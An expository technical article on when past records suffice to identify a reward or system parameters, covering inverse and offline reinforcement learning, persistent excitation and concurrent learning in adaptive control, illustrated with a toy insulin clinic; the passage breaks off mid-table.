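# When Past Records Are Enough to Identify an Objective Without Risky Exploration

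## What does it mean to recover an objective from past records?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A learner observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and looks for a way of acting that earns the most reward over time. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed dataset of past situations and actions, sometimes with rewards, outcomes or comparisons, and cannot collect more. Control engineers work on a closely related problem in which they minimize a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

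Recovering an objective from records means working out, from what somebody did and perhaps from how it turned out, the function that ranks one way of acting above another. That function is identifiable if the records determine it uniquely, possibly up to a stated set of equivalent answers such as a change of scale. Identifiability concerns what could be determined from unlimited records, which is a separate question from how many records a good estimate needs. If two objectives would have produced exactly the same records, collecting more cannot distinguish them.

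### A clinic and its patients

In a toy model of a diabetes clinic, the *state* is whether a patient's blood glucose is high or in range at a given visit, and the *action* is whether the clinician keeps the insulin dose or raises it. Suppose that raising the dose brings high glucose into range by the next visit but has no effect on glucose already in range, and that keeping the dose leaves glucose unchanged. In a real clinic, the next state would depend partly on chance. If its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a *Markov decision process*.

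A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The *behavior policy* is the one that produced the records, which here is to raise the dose when glucose is high and otherwise leave it unchanged. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. In this example, the reward is 1 for a visit with glucose in range and 0 for a visit with high glucose, minus an amount k whenever the clinician raises the dose, to account for the burden of the extra insulin.

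A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t visits ahead by γᵗ. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under that policy. With γ = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for a patient in range and −0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.8 for a patient with high glucose. A state and an action together also have a value. Keeping the dose once when glucose is high, then following the usual policy, has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92.

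The *occupancy* of a policy measures how often it visits each pair of state and action. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted form, (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which sums to one over all pairs. For a patient who arrives with high glucose, the clinic's policy has an occupancy of 0.1 for raising the dose when glucose is high and 0.9 for keeping the dose when glucose is in range. Weighting the rewards by these numbers gives 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.88, which is the policy's value, 8.8, times 1 − γ. The same relation holds for any policy, so a policy's value depends on the policy only through its occupancy.

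The other two pairs have occupancy zero. The records contain no patient with high glucose whose dose stayed the same, so the figure of 7.92 rests on a supposition about what would have happened. (Offline reinforcement learning measures such gaps with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between a policy's occupancy and the frequency of the same pair in the records.)

The direct way to fill the gap is to leave some patients' glucose high and see what happens. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, consider that risk to patients unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Even a trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges, as Steier (2025) points out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*.

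Medical researchers work almost entirely from records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulator, and 45 had relied on historical data alone. The review also shows that "state" and "action" are partly constructed by the analyst. Of the 50 studies, 43 used data that had been resampled into regular time steps. When the same team resampled real intensive-care records this way, more than 70 percent of the glucose readings that had prompted an insulin change within the same time step appeared to be results of that change. Everything below assumes that the records list states and actions in the order they happened.

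### What the records contain, and what is missing

The simplest records show only what an expert did. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes them as a log of states, actions and next states without rewards. In one of Kang's examples, a health economist observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to quantify the trade-off between risk and benefit behind them. The reward function is unknown. Suppose the economist at the toy clinic knows everything except k and assumes that the clinician's policy is optimal. Raising the dose of a patient with high glucose reduces the immediate reward by k and adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 from later visits, while leaving glucose high forever yields 0. The clinician's policy is therefore optimal for every k from 0 to 9, and records of more visits and patients will never narrow that range.

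The range is a small example of a *feasible reward set*, the set of all reward functions consistent with the records. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on learning rewards from behavior, starts by characterizing this set for a given optimal policy.

If the clinic also recorded the reward at each visit, we can read k directly from a single raised dose. The unknown is then the value function, especially for policies the clinic did not follow. Estimating how well one policy would do from records produced by another is called *off-policy evaluation*. For a policy that leaves some high patients alone, this estimate needs rewards and next states that the clinic's records don't contain.

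Sometimes a judgment applies to a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions for one patient, rather than to a single visit. The judgment may be an outcome label. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a hospital study, covers treatment decisions whose outcome, death in hospital or survival, comes only later. The judgment may instead be a comparison, in which a reviewer picks the better of two trajectories. Language model developers collect many records of this kind. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), for example, uses prompts, pairs of responses and binary preferences between them. Such preferences identify only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses doesn't change which one is preferred.

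With labels and comparisons, the unknown is again a reward function, but it is the judge's rather than that of the person who acted. For example, suppose two patients arrive with high glucose and each is followed for three visits. The first gets a higher dose and is in range at the next two visits, for a return (total discounted reward) of −k + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 − k. The second keeps the old dose and stays high, for a return of 0. If a reviewer who judges by return prefers the first trajectory, the reviewer's k is at most 1.71.

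Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of such evidence as a constraint on the reward function. Combining several pieces leaves only the reward functions that satisfy every constraint. The clinician's actions allow k between 0 and 9, and the reviewer's verdict rules out values above 1.71, so together they leave k between 0 and 1.71.

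### How much of the objective does anyone need?

The strictest goal is to find the exact parameters, which means being able to tell k = 0.2 from k = 0.3. An economist who wants to publish the burden that clinicians assign to a higher dose needs the exact values or close estimates.

It is often enough to narrow the parameters to a set of equivalent answers. Adding 5 to every reward in the clinic raises the value of every policy by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and doubling every reward doubles every value. Neither change reorders the policies, so little is lost if the records cannot rule it out. But which changes are harmless depends on what the reward function is for. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies an unknown reward that is added to a different known reward in each task. Two candidates for the unknown reward are *behaviorally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal policies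 in every possible task, and the paper proves that this happens only when they differ by one constant across all states. Doubling the unknown reward is not harmless in this setting, because it changes that reward's weight relative to the known one. The paper argues that identifying a reward function should mean finding its equivalence class and nothing finer. A person's behavior in a single task is not enough to identify that class.

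The least demanding goal is to learn enough to choose a good policy. The clinician's actions left k anywhere from 0 to 9, which is too wide a range to help the economist. But every k strictly between those limits has the same best policy, so the range is enough for someone who only wants to run the clinic well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give the general condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the (unlimited) data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) what one wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions that would generate the same data also give the same answer, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Skalse and colleagues find that most common sources of data meet this condition when the task is to compute an optimal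 policy for the environment the data came from. Noise-free comparisons are an exception, because they only rank trajectories, and choosing under uncertainty also requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than another. These results also assume that people generate the data in the way the learner supposes, and human experts are rarely exactly optimal.

An agent can even act well without checking whether the candidates agree. A policy's value depends only on its occupancy, so a policy with the same occupancy as the expert's earns exactly what the expert earns, whatever the reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features, in which case matching the expert's average features is enough. Their algorithm may never recover the reward function, but it returns a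 policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward function. It does not guarantee an improvement on the expert's performance.

Records that are enough for one decision may not be enough for the next. Suppose the clinic's insulin runs out and the substitute, which has the same burden k, brings high glucose into range only half the time. The value of using it at every visit with high glucose is V = −k + 0.9 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 V), so V = (4.5 − k)/0.55. The substitute is worth using only if k is below 4.5, but k could be anywhere from 0 to 9. Lazzati and Metelli propose measuring how much this uncertainty matters by the worst loss over the feasible set, after making the choice that minimizes that loss. If the clinic must either always or never use the substitute, it risks losing about 8.2 with either choice, where a patient permanently in range is worth 10. The reviewer's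 single comparison removes this risk because it limits k to at most 1.71, so the substitute is worth using even though the exact value of k is still unknown.

### The linear case

Most conditions in this subject extend a fact about linear regression. Let θ be a vector of unknown parameters, and let φᵢ be the vector of known quantities that multiplies θ at recorded moment i, called the *regressor* or, in machine learning, the feature vector. Without noise, each record gives one equation, yᵢ = φᵢᵀθ. The *Gram matrix* G = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ is the sum of the outer products of all the recorded regressors.

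Suppose θ + u fits the records as well as θ does. Then φᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, so uᵀGu = Σᵢ (φᵢᵀu)² = 0. Such a nonzero u exists exactly when G lacks full rank. If G has full rank, the solution is unique and equals G⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ.

Suppose drug A lowers glucose by θ₁, drug B lowers it by θ₂, and the effects add. If the clinic always prescribes the drugs together, every record has regressor (1, 1) and shows the same total fall, say 5. The pairs (5, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4) all fit these records. After n patients, the Gram matrix is n times a matrix of ones, with eigenvalues 2n and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), the direction in which one drug's effect rises and the other's falls by the same amount. Adding patients on both drugs increases the first eigenvalue but leaves the second at 0. A single record from a patient on drug A alone, with regressor (1, 0) and a fall of 4, is enough to determine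 that θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 1.

Real measurements are noisy, so full rank does not guarantee a precise estimate. If each yᵢ carries an independent error with mean zero and variance σ², the least-squares estimate of θ has covariance σ²G⁻¹, so the estimate of any combination vᵀθ has variance σ² vᵀG⁻¹v. The variances below, in units of σ², are for 100 patients on both drugs, without and with the extra patient.

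| Quantity | Direction v | 100 records at (1, 1) | The same, plus one at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the effects | (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Effect of drug A | (1, 0) | not determined | 1 |
| Effect of drug B | (0, 1) | not determined | 1.01 |
| Difference of the effects | (1, −1) | not determined | 4.01 |

The extra record makes everything identifiable, but what it adds depends on a single patient. This weakness shows up in the smallest eigenvalue of G, which is about 0.5, while the other is about 200. The largest value of vᵀG⁻¹v over unit vectors v is the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) presents the corresponding requirement in offline reinforcement learning, *feature coverage*, which is that the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the feature vectors must exceed a fixed positive bound. This is enough for ordinary supervised learning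 if the true function lies in the class the learner considers, an assumption called *realizability*. Adaptive control has traditionally used a similar requirement, called persistent excitation, which applies to every time window of fixed length.

The form y = φᵀθ applies to trajectory returns as well as drug effects. A trajectory's return y is a weighted sum of rewards, where θ lists the reward of every state-action pair and φ lists the discounted number of times the trajectory visits each pair. Each trajectory with a measured return therefore gives one such equation. If every patient in the first clinic arrives high, gets a higher dose and is in range for the next two visits, every record gives the same equation, r(high, raise) + 1.71 r(in range, keep) = y, so the records can't determine the two rewards separately.

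A learner that needs only part of θ can do without a large smallest eigenvalue. Amortila and colleagues make this point for decisions with no later consequences, where the value of a policy is φ₀ᵀθ and φ₀ is the average feature vector of the actions it would take. Only errors along φ₀ matter, and their bound for this single direction does not grow with the number of parameters. In the example, 100 records at (1, 1) are excellent evidence about a policy of prescribing both drugs, even though they reveal little about each drug separately.

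Choosing between policies requires accuracy along the directions in which they differ. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for linear programs with an unknown c, which minimize a cost cᵀx over a region defined by linear constraints. In the noise-free case, the data suffice to find the optimum if and only if, together with prior knowledge about c, they span all the differences between decisions x that could be optimal given that knowledge. The paper's example is a city that plans a subway line and must decide where to survey construction costs. If both ends of the line are in the north, streets far to the south hardly matter. At the clinic, the original records cover the direction (1, 1), which is needed to compare both drugs with no drug, but entirely miss (1, −1), which is needed to compare drug A with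 drug B.

This test requires data that would settle the decision whatever the true parameters are. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) uses a weaker condition, *pointwise sufficiency*, which requires only that all parameters compatible with the measurements obtained lead to the same optimal decisions. Suppose earlier research shows that drug B never lowers glucose by more than 2. The sum in the records is 5, so drug A accounts for at least 3 and is the better drug, even though neither effect is known exactly. If the sum had been 3, the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) would both have been possible, and the same number of records would not have shown which drug is better.

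## When can stored data replace continual excitation in adaptive control?

An adaptive controller estimates a system's unknown parameters while controlling it. An autopilot, for example, may have to correct for aerodynamic forces that its designers knew only roughly. Unlike someone with a fixed set of clinic records, the controller keeps receiving data, but those data depend on its own behavior. A good controller holds the system steady, which produces the same regressor over and over, as in the clinic that always prescribes both drugs together. The classical remedy is to keep disturbing the system. A newer one is to save data from informative moments and keep learning from them after the system has settled.

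### The gradient update and persistent excitation

Suppose that at each time t the controller measures y(t) = φ(t)ᵀθ, where it knows the regressor φ(t) and θ is an unknown constant vector. Let θ̂ be the current estimate and θ̃ = θ − θ̂ its error. The prediction error y − φᵀθ̂ then equals φᵀθ̃. Moving the estimate downhill on half the squared prediction error gives the gradient update:

dθ̂/dt = Γφ(y − φᵀθ̂), and therefore dθ̃/dt = −Γφφᵀθ̃.

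Here Γ is a positive definite matrix of learning rates. The matrix φφᵀ has rank one, so at any instant the update responds to the error in only one direction. In *Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence under Finite Excitation*, Cho, Shin and colleagues attribute the need for continual excitation to this rank deficiency.

In the two-drug example, the true effects are θ = (4, 1). If both estimates start at 0, Γ is the identity matrix, and the regressor stays at (1, 1), the sum of the estimates approaches 5 while their difference stays at 0. The estimates therefore converge to (2.5, 2.5), which gives the correct effect for the combination but is off by 1.5 for each drug.

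Persistent excitation rules this out by requiring the regressor to keep changing direction. It holds if there are a window length T > 0 and a margin α > 0 such that

∫ₜᵗ⁺ᵀ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ⪰ αI for every t ≥ 0.

Here, ⪰ means that every eigenvalue of the integral, a Gram matrix over a moving time window, is at least α. Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, interprets this condition in two equivalent ways. The first is that the accumulated squared prediction error must curve upward in every parameter direction by at least a fixed amount in every window. The second is that, if the noise is Gaussian, the integral divided by the noise variance is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values.

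Continual excitation is necessary and sufficient for uniform exponential convergence in several adaptive schemes, according to *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues, 2025). *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it sufficient but not necessary for convergence. These claims are consistent because convergence can be slower than exponential. For example, with one parameter, Γ = 1 and φ² = 1/(1 + t), the excitation eventually falls below any fixed margin, but the error is θ̃(0)/(1 + t), which goes to zero.

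### Why good tracking doesn't identify the parameters

In *model reference adaptive control*, the designer specifies a reference model that behaves as the real system should. The tracking error e is the difference between the two. In a simple one-dimensional version, the error and the update are

de/dt = −e + φᵀθ̃ and dθ̂/dt = φe.

Let V be the *Lyapunov function* ½e² + ½|θ̃|². Differentiating gives dV/dt = e(−e + φᵀθ̃) − θ̃ᵀφe = −e². The terms containing θ̃ cancel, which is why designers choose this update. V never increases, so both errors stay bounded, and with a bounded regressor the tracking error goes to zero. But −e² doesn't depend on θ̃, so the parameter error need not go to zero. With φ held at (1, 1), the errors in the two drug effects end up at 1.5 and −1.5, which cancel in φᵀθ̃.

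The leftover error matters when conditions change. Cho and colleagues list parameter drift and sudden "bursting" among the instabilities that can occur without persistent excitation. A common safeguard, called σ-modification, pulls the estimates toward zero to keep them bounded. Patil points out that such a penalty makes the answer unique without making the data more informative. With one record at (1, 1) and a penalty of 0.05(θ̂₁² + θ̂₂²) added to half the squared prediction error, the unique best estimate is about (2.38, 2.38). The record fits (4, 1) better, but the penalty is lower for small, equal numbers.

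### Which inputs are rich enough?

An engineer usually controls the regressor only indirectly, by choosing the system's input. An input is *sufficiently rich* if it makes the relevant regressor persistently exciting. Borghesi and colleagues study sufficient richness for linear systems xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ with n state variables and m inputs. They assume the system is stable and *reachable*, meaning suitable inputs can steer the state anywhere. Their conditions concern the vector formed by stacking recent inputs.

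| Regressor | One input: necessary and sufficient | Several inputs: sufficient | Several inputs: necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State x | The last n inputs excite all n directions | The last n inputs excite all nm directions | The last n inputs excite at least n directions |
| State and input (x, u) | The last n + 1 inputs excite all n + 1 directions | The last n + 1 inputs excite all (n + 1)m directions | The last n + 1 inputs excite at least n + m directions |

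With a single input, the conditions don't depend on A or B, so an engineer can check them without knowing the system. A constant input excites one direction of the stack, and a typical sinusoid excites two. With three state variables, estimating A and B requires the pair (x, u) to span four directions, which takes two sinusoids of different frequencies.

With several inputs, the necessary and sufficient conditions for fully exciting (x, u) differ, because an input that is rich enough for one system may not be for another. For seven state variables and three inputs, the sufficient condition requires 24 directions and the necessary one requires 10. Borghesi and colleagues give an example in which five sinusoids, spread over the three inputs, fully excite (x, u) with only 10 directions. In another example of the same size, the input values from the last seven time steps excite all 21 of their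 directions, but (x, u) is still not fully excited. Closing the gap between the conditions would require more knowledge of A and B.

Their proof also shows why records of routine operation are often poor. In the one-input case, if the state isn't persistently exciting, there must be arbitrarily long stretches in which the input is almost a fixed linear function of the state. Conversely, if the behavior policy is always u = Kx, then (x, u) never leaves an n-dimensional subspace, and no amount of such data can separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state.

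The aerospace engineers Chowdhary and Johnson note that many applications cannot spare the energy that rich inputs require, and Cho and colleagues object to the constant oscillation these inputs cause. Persistent excitation also cannot be verified during operation, because it is a condition on all future time windows.

### Adding stored data to the update

In 2010, Girish Chowdhary and Eric Johnson proposed a way around this in *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* (2010). In *concurrent learning*, the controller saves p past regressors φⱼ with their measurements yⱼ and uses them alongside the current data:

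dθ̂/dt = Γφ(y − φᵀθ̂) + Γ Σⱼ φⱼ(yⱼ − φⱼᵀθ̂).

The saved measurements stay the same, but the controller keeps comparing them with its latest estimate. Since yⱼ = φⱼᵀθ, each bracket in the sum equals φⱼᵀθ̃, and the parameter error follows

dθ̃/dt = −Γ(φφᵀ + G)θ̃, where G = Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ.

The rank condition is that G has full rank, so the controller needs at least as many linearly independent stored regressors as there are parameters. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of G, which is then positive, and let Γ = γI. For V = ½|θ̃|²,

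dV/dt = −γ(φᵀθ̃)² − γθ̃ᵀGθ̃ ≤ −γλ|θ̃|² = −2γλV.

Therefore |θ̃(t)| ≤ e^(−γλt)|θ̃(0)|. The error shrinks exponentially at a guaranteed rate set by the smallest eigenvalue, even if the current regressor is constant or zero.

The same term also fixes the tracking problem. If the update becomes dθ̂/dt = φe + Σⱼ φⱼ(yⱼ − φⱼᵀθ̂), then V = ½e² + ½|θ̃|² satisfies dV/dt = −e² − θ̃ᵀGθ̃. Both errors now appear on the right-hand side, so both decay exponentially at a rate of at least min(1, λ). More informative data no longer improve this guarantee once λ exceeds 1, the rate at which the tracking error would decay by itself.

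Suppose the stored points are (1, 1), with a fall of 5, and (1, 0), with a fall of 4. The Gram matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38. If the estimates start again from 0, with γ = 1 and only the stored data, the error halves every 0.26 time units in the direction the data constrain best and every 1.8 in the direction they constrain least. After 5 time units the estimates are about (3.90, 1.16), and nearly all the remaining error is in the second direction. With (1, 1) alone, the estimates would have settled at (2.5, 2.5).

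The rank condition involves only past data, so the controller can check it during operation. Chowdhary's doctoral thesis of the same title reports flight tests on unmanned aircraft. It also describes the problem the method is meant to solve, that conventional adaptive controllers improve little even when they track the same command repeatedly. A variant in *Theory and flight-Test validation of a concurrent-learning adaptive controller* lets stored data change the estimate only in directions that the current update doesn't change, so that old data can't make the controller less responsive to new data.

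A stack of data recorded before the controller starts also works if it meets the rank condition. This case is closest to learning from a fixed dataset. The system must still have been excited at some point, deliberately or by accident, but it doesn't have to be excited again.

### Choosing which moments to keep

A controller has limited memory, and the convergence rate depends on which points it stores. The algorithm in Chowdhary and Johnson's *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning* first fills the memory with points that differ sufficiently from the last one stored. Once the memory is full, the algorithm tries each new point in place of every stored point in turn. It makes the swap that most increases the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the stored regressors, provided that at least one swap increases it. This singular value is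 the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of G.

If the two slots hold (1, 1) and (1, 0), another patient on both drugs would change nothing. A patient on drug B alone would add the regressor (0, 1). Replacing (1, 0) with this point leaves the smallest eigenvalue of G at 0.38, but replacing (1, 1) turns G into the identity matrix and raises the smallest eigenvalue to 1. So the algorithm drops the data point from the patient who took both drugs.

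Chowdhary and Johnson tested the algorithm on a simulation of *wing rock*, a rolling oscillation that can damage agile aircraft. The unknown part of the roll acceleration was a weighted sum of six known functions of roll angle and roll rate. The simulated aircraft started at a roll angle of 1.2 degrees and a roll rate of 1 degree per second, and the controller ran for 40 seconds in steps of 0.005 seconds. All runs used a learning rate of 2, but they differed in how the controller stored data.

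| Method | Smallest singular value at the end | Parameter estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No stored data | – | Stopped changing when the aircraft settled, without reaching the true values |
| Fill the memory once and keep it | 0.0265 | Moved toward the true values but were not close after 40 seconds |
| Replace the oldest point | 0.0980 | Came closer |
| Maximize the smallest singular value | 0.3519 | Reached the true values within 20 seconds |

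The order matches the theory's prediction, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The paper's text describes these values as singular values of the Gram matrix, while the plot's axis label refers to the matrix of stored regressors. The guaranteed rate rises about 13-fold from the worst stack to the best if the text is correct, or about 176-fold if the label is correct, because the values must then be squared. The result also comes from a single simulated system, and the controller had exactly the right six functions.

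In discrete time, the largest eigenvalue also limits the step size γ. The update θ̃ₖ₊₁ = (I − γG)θ̃ₖ diverges in some direction when γ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so storing many similar records requires smaller steps. Tatari, Panayiotou and Polycarpou therefore choose points to maximize the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest in *Nonlinear Discrete-time System Identification without Persistence of Excitation* (2021). That ratio is 0.15 for the two points (1, 1) and (1, 0), but only 0.0025 for 100 copies of (1, 1) and one of (1, 0).

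### Excitation that is brief or incomplete

*Finite excitation* requires the integral in the definition of persistent excitation to have full rank over one interval, rather than over every window. Suppose a patient takes a steady dose of drug A while the dose of drug B tapers off, so that φ(t) = (1, e⁻ᵗ). The smallest eigenvalue of the integral is about 0.023 over the first unit of time, but about 0.0000015 over a window of the same length starting at t = 5. The regressor is finitely but not persistently exciting, so a controller must store the early data to use them later.

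Accumulating all the data in a matrix with a forgetting factor doesn't work for long, because the old information decays after the excitation ends. Cho and colleagues keep such a matrix but also store the best version seen so far, and they prove exponential convergence under finite excitation. *Extended Deterministic Learning under Local Finite-Time Excitation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks in which the controller brings a system to rest. In these tasks, the data are informative only while the system is coming to rest, and the method keeps that information for later use.

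Sometimes the data never reach full rank. The regressor (sin t, −sin t), an example from Cao and colleagues, never stops oscillating but gives information only about the difference θ₁ − θ₂. Their algorithm finds which directions the data excite as it runs. Without noise, the error in those directions goes to zero exponentially, while the remaining directions stay undetermined.

Cao and colleagues also show how several estimators can make up for directions missing from each other's data by communicating with their neighbors. For example, the clinic that always prescribes both drugs could identify their separate effects by pooling its records with those of a clinic that prescribes only drug A, if the effects are the same at both.

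### When the stored data are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the stored measurements are exact. For a physical system with dx/dt = Y(x)θ + g(x)u, where Y and g are known, the measurement paired with the regressor Y(x) is dx/dt − g(x)u. Sensors usually record x but not dx/dt, so the controller must estimate dx/dt. Because the data are old, it can smooth out noise by using readings from both before and after each estimate's time.

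Suppose each stored measurement has an error dⱼ, so that yⱼ = φⱼᵀθ + dⱼ. With stored data alone, the estimation error θ̃ converges to −G⁻¹ Σⱼ φⱼdⱼ, whose length is at most |Σⱼ φⱼdⱼ|/λ. In the drug example, recording a fall of 4.5 instead of 4 for the patient on drug A alone makes the estimates converge exponentially to the wrong values, (4.5, 0.5). Reusing the same record for longer doesn't average out its error, though new measurements might.

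One solution is to avoid derivatives. Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015), in *Integral Concurrent Learning*, integrate the equation over a short interval of length Δ, which gives

x(tⱼ) − x(tⱼ − Δ) − ∫ g(x)u dτ = (∫ Y(x) dτ) θ.

The left side can be computed from states and inputs alone, and the regressor is the integral of Y. In a Monte Carlo simulation, this integral version was more robust to noise than the version with derivatives.

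Another approach is to replace bad data once better data arrive. Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017), in *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*, estimate the derivative with an *observer*, a running model that corrects itself against the measured state. Its early estimates can be far off, so the controller learns from one stack of data while filling another. It switches to the new stack and starts refilling the other only when the new stack's smallest singular value is high enough and enough time has passed since the last switch.

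They compared the new method with numerical differentiation on a simulated two-link robot arm with four unknown parameters, whose true values ranged from 1.1 to 8.45. Both methods used the settings that gave the lowest error over five runs. With a noise variance of 0.005, the root-mean-square error was 0.27 for the new method and 1.75 for numerical differentiation. With a variance of 0.1, the errors were 0.46 and 17.55. The theory behind the method doesn't cover measurement noise, so its robustness to noise has been shown only in simulation here.

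Purging also brings back some of the need for excitation, which must last long enough for at least two purges, one to remove the arbitrary starting data and another to remove data from the observer's early phase. The analysis then guarantees that the parameter error falls below a bound, which higher learning gains can make as small as desired. It guarantees zero error only if excitation persists and the model has exactly the right form.

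The rank check can give a wrong result when the controller must also estimate the state. *Adaptive Observer of Nonlinear One-Sided Lipschitz Systems Using Estimated State Regressors* (2026) computes the Gram matrix from estimated states and freezes the stack once the smallest eigenvalue reaches a chosen margin. The matrix for the true states is certain to have full rank only if that margin exceeds the size of the difference between the two matrices, so a barely positive eigenvalue is weak evidence that it does.

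Accurate records also become misleading when the parameters change. *Concurrent learning adaptive control with directional forgetting* (Lee, Shin and Tsourdos, 2019) addresses this with a scheme for tracking time-varying parameters. Directional forgetting generally means discounting old information only in the directions that new data cover, so the controller keeps information that the new data can't replace.

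A wrong set of functions in the regressor is harder to notice. Suppose drug B alone lowers glucose by only 0.5, but the two drugs reinforce each other and together lower it by an extra 0.5. The records at (1, 1) and (1, 0) still show falls of 5 and 4. They have full rank and fit the additive model perfectly, but they give drug B an effect of 1, twice the true value. Checking rank tests only whether the data determine the parameters of the assumed model, not whether that model can represent the true effects (realizability). A record from a patient on drug B alone would expose the error. Tatari and colleagues prove that the estimates reach the true parameters in a finite number of steps when the model is exact. When no parameter values make it exact, they prove only that the estimates reach a bounded region around the best ones.

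### From parameters to a value function

Excitation is also a problem when a controller learns to minimize a long-run cost. A controller that learns from its own path needs data from many states, but it also has to bring the system to the target to learn what happens there. Engineers usually add an exploration signal to the input. *Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* (Kamalapurkar, Walters and Dixon, 2013) states that no analytical method exists for computing a suitable signal for nonlinear systems.

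Their alternative uses a model to explore on paper. The system is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u and the running cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. They approximate the optimal value function, which here is the lowest achievable future cost, by V̂(x) = Ŵᵀσ(x), where σ is a vector of L chosen functions. For the optimal value function and policy, the running cost exactly balances the rate at which the remaining cost falls. The *Bellman error* is the amount by which an estimate violates this balance:

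δ = ωᵀŴ + xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with ω = σ′(x)(f(x) + g(x)u).

Here σ′ is the matrix of derivatives of σ. For a given policy, the error is linear in the unknown weights, with ω as the regressor. A controller with a model of f and g can calculate ω at any state, even one it has never visited. So it can choose N points around the target and adjust the weights to reduce the Bellman error at those points. The rank condition now requires the sum of the matrices ωᵢωᵢᵀ, each divided by a positive normalizing factor, to have rank L at all times.

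This needs a good deal of prior knowledge. The designer must know g, which describes how inputs affect the system, and must know that f(x) = Y(x)θ for known functions Y. The controller then estimates θ by concurrent learning from recorded states, which requires the earlier rank condition as well. It must measure the full state, and it must know Q and R. (Using stored data to estimate another agent's cost is a separate problem.)

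A one-dimensional example shows how the method depends on the model. Let dx/dt = θx + u, with running cost x² + u² and value function wx². For the policy u = −ax, the regressor is ω = 2x²(θ − a), and the Bellman error is 2x²(θ − a)w + (1 + a²)x². If θ = 0.75, the optimal policy has a = 2, and setting the error to zero at any single point other than x = 0 gives w = 2. But if the controller uses θ = 0.5 instead, the same method gives a = w ≈ 1.62. The Bellman error would still be zero at every chosen point, because the controller calculates it from the same wrong model.

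Unlike the rank condition for stored data, this one can also fail after it has been met, because the regressors ωᵢ depend on the current estimates of the parameters and the policy, which keep changing. In the example, the regressors vanish at every x if the estimate of θ equals a, since the model then predicts that the state won't move. Kamalapurkar and colleagues acknowledge that one generally can't guarantee the condition in advance, and recommend choosing many more points than weights. They prove that the policy ends up within a bounded distance of the optimal one if the rank conditions hold and the gains are large enough.

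## Can records support good control without identifying the system?

The rank conditions described so far guarantee that stored data determine every parameter. A controller may not need every parameter, just as choosing the better of two drugs didn't require knowing their exact effects. For linear systems, control theorists have worked out which tasks require full identification.

The system is again xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, with n state variables, m inputs and unknown A and B. In the one-dimensional example, x is the deviation of a patient's glucose from its target, u is the clinician's correction, and the deviation at the next visit is x⁺ = ax + bu. We assume for now that the records are exact.

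### What one rich trajectory determines

Suppose a = 1.2 and b = 1, so an untreated deviation grows by 20 percent per visit. A patient starts on target, and the corrections over five visits are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The deviations are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.2. Cutting this record into overlapping windows of two visits gives four columns:

| | Visits 1–2 | Visits 2–3 | Visits 3–4 | Visits 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
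| First correction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second correction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second deviation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

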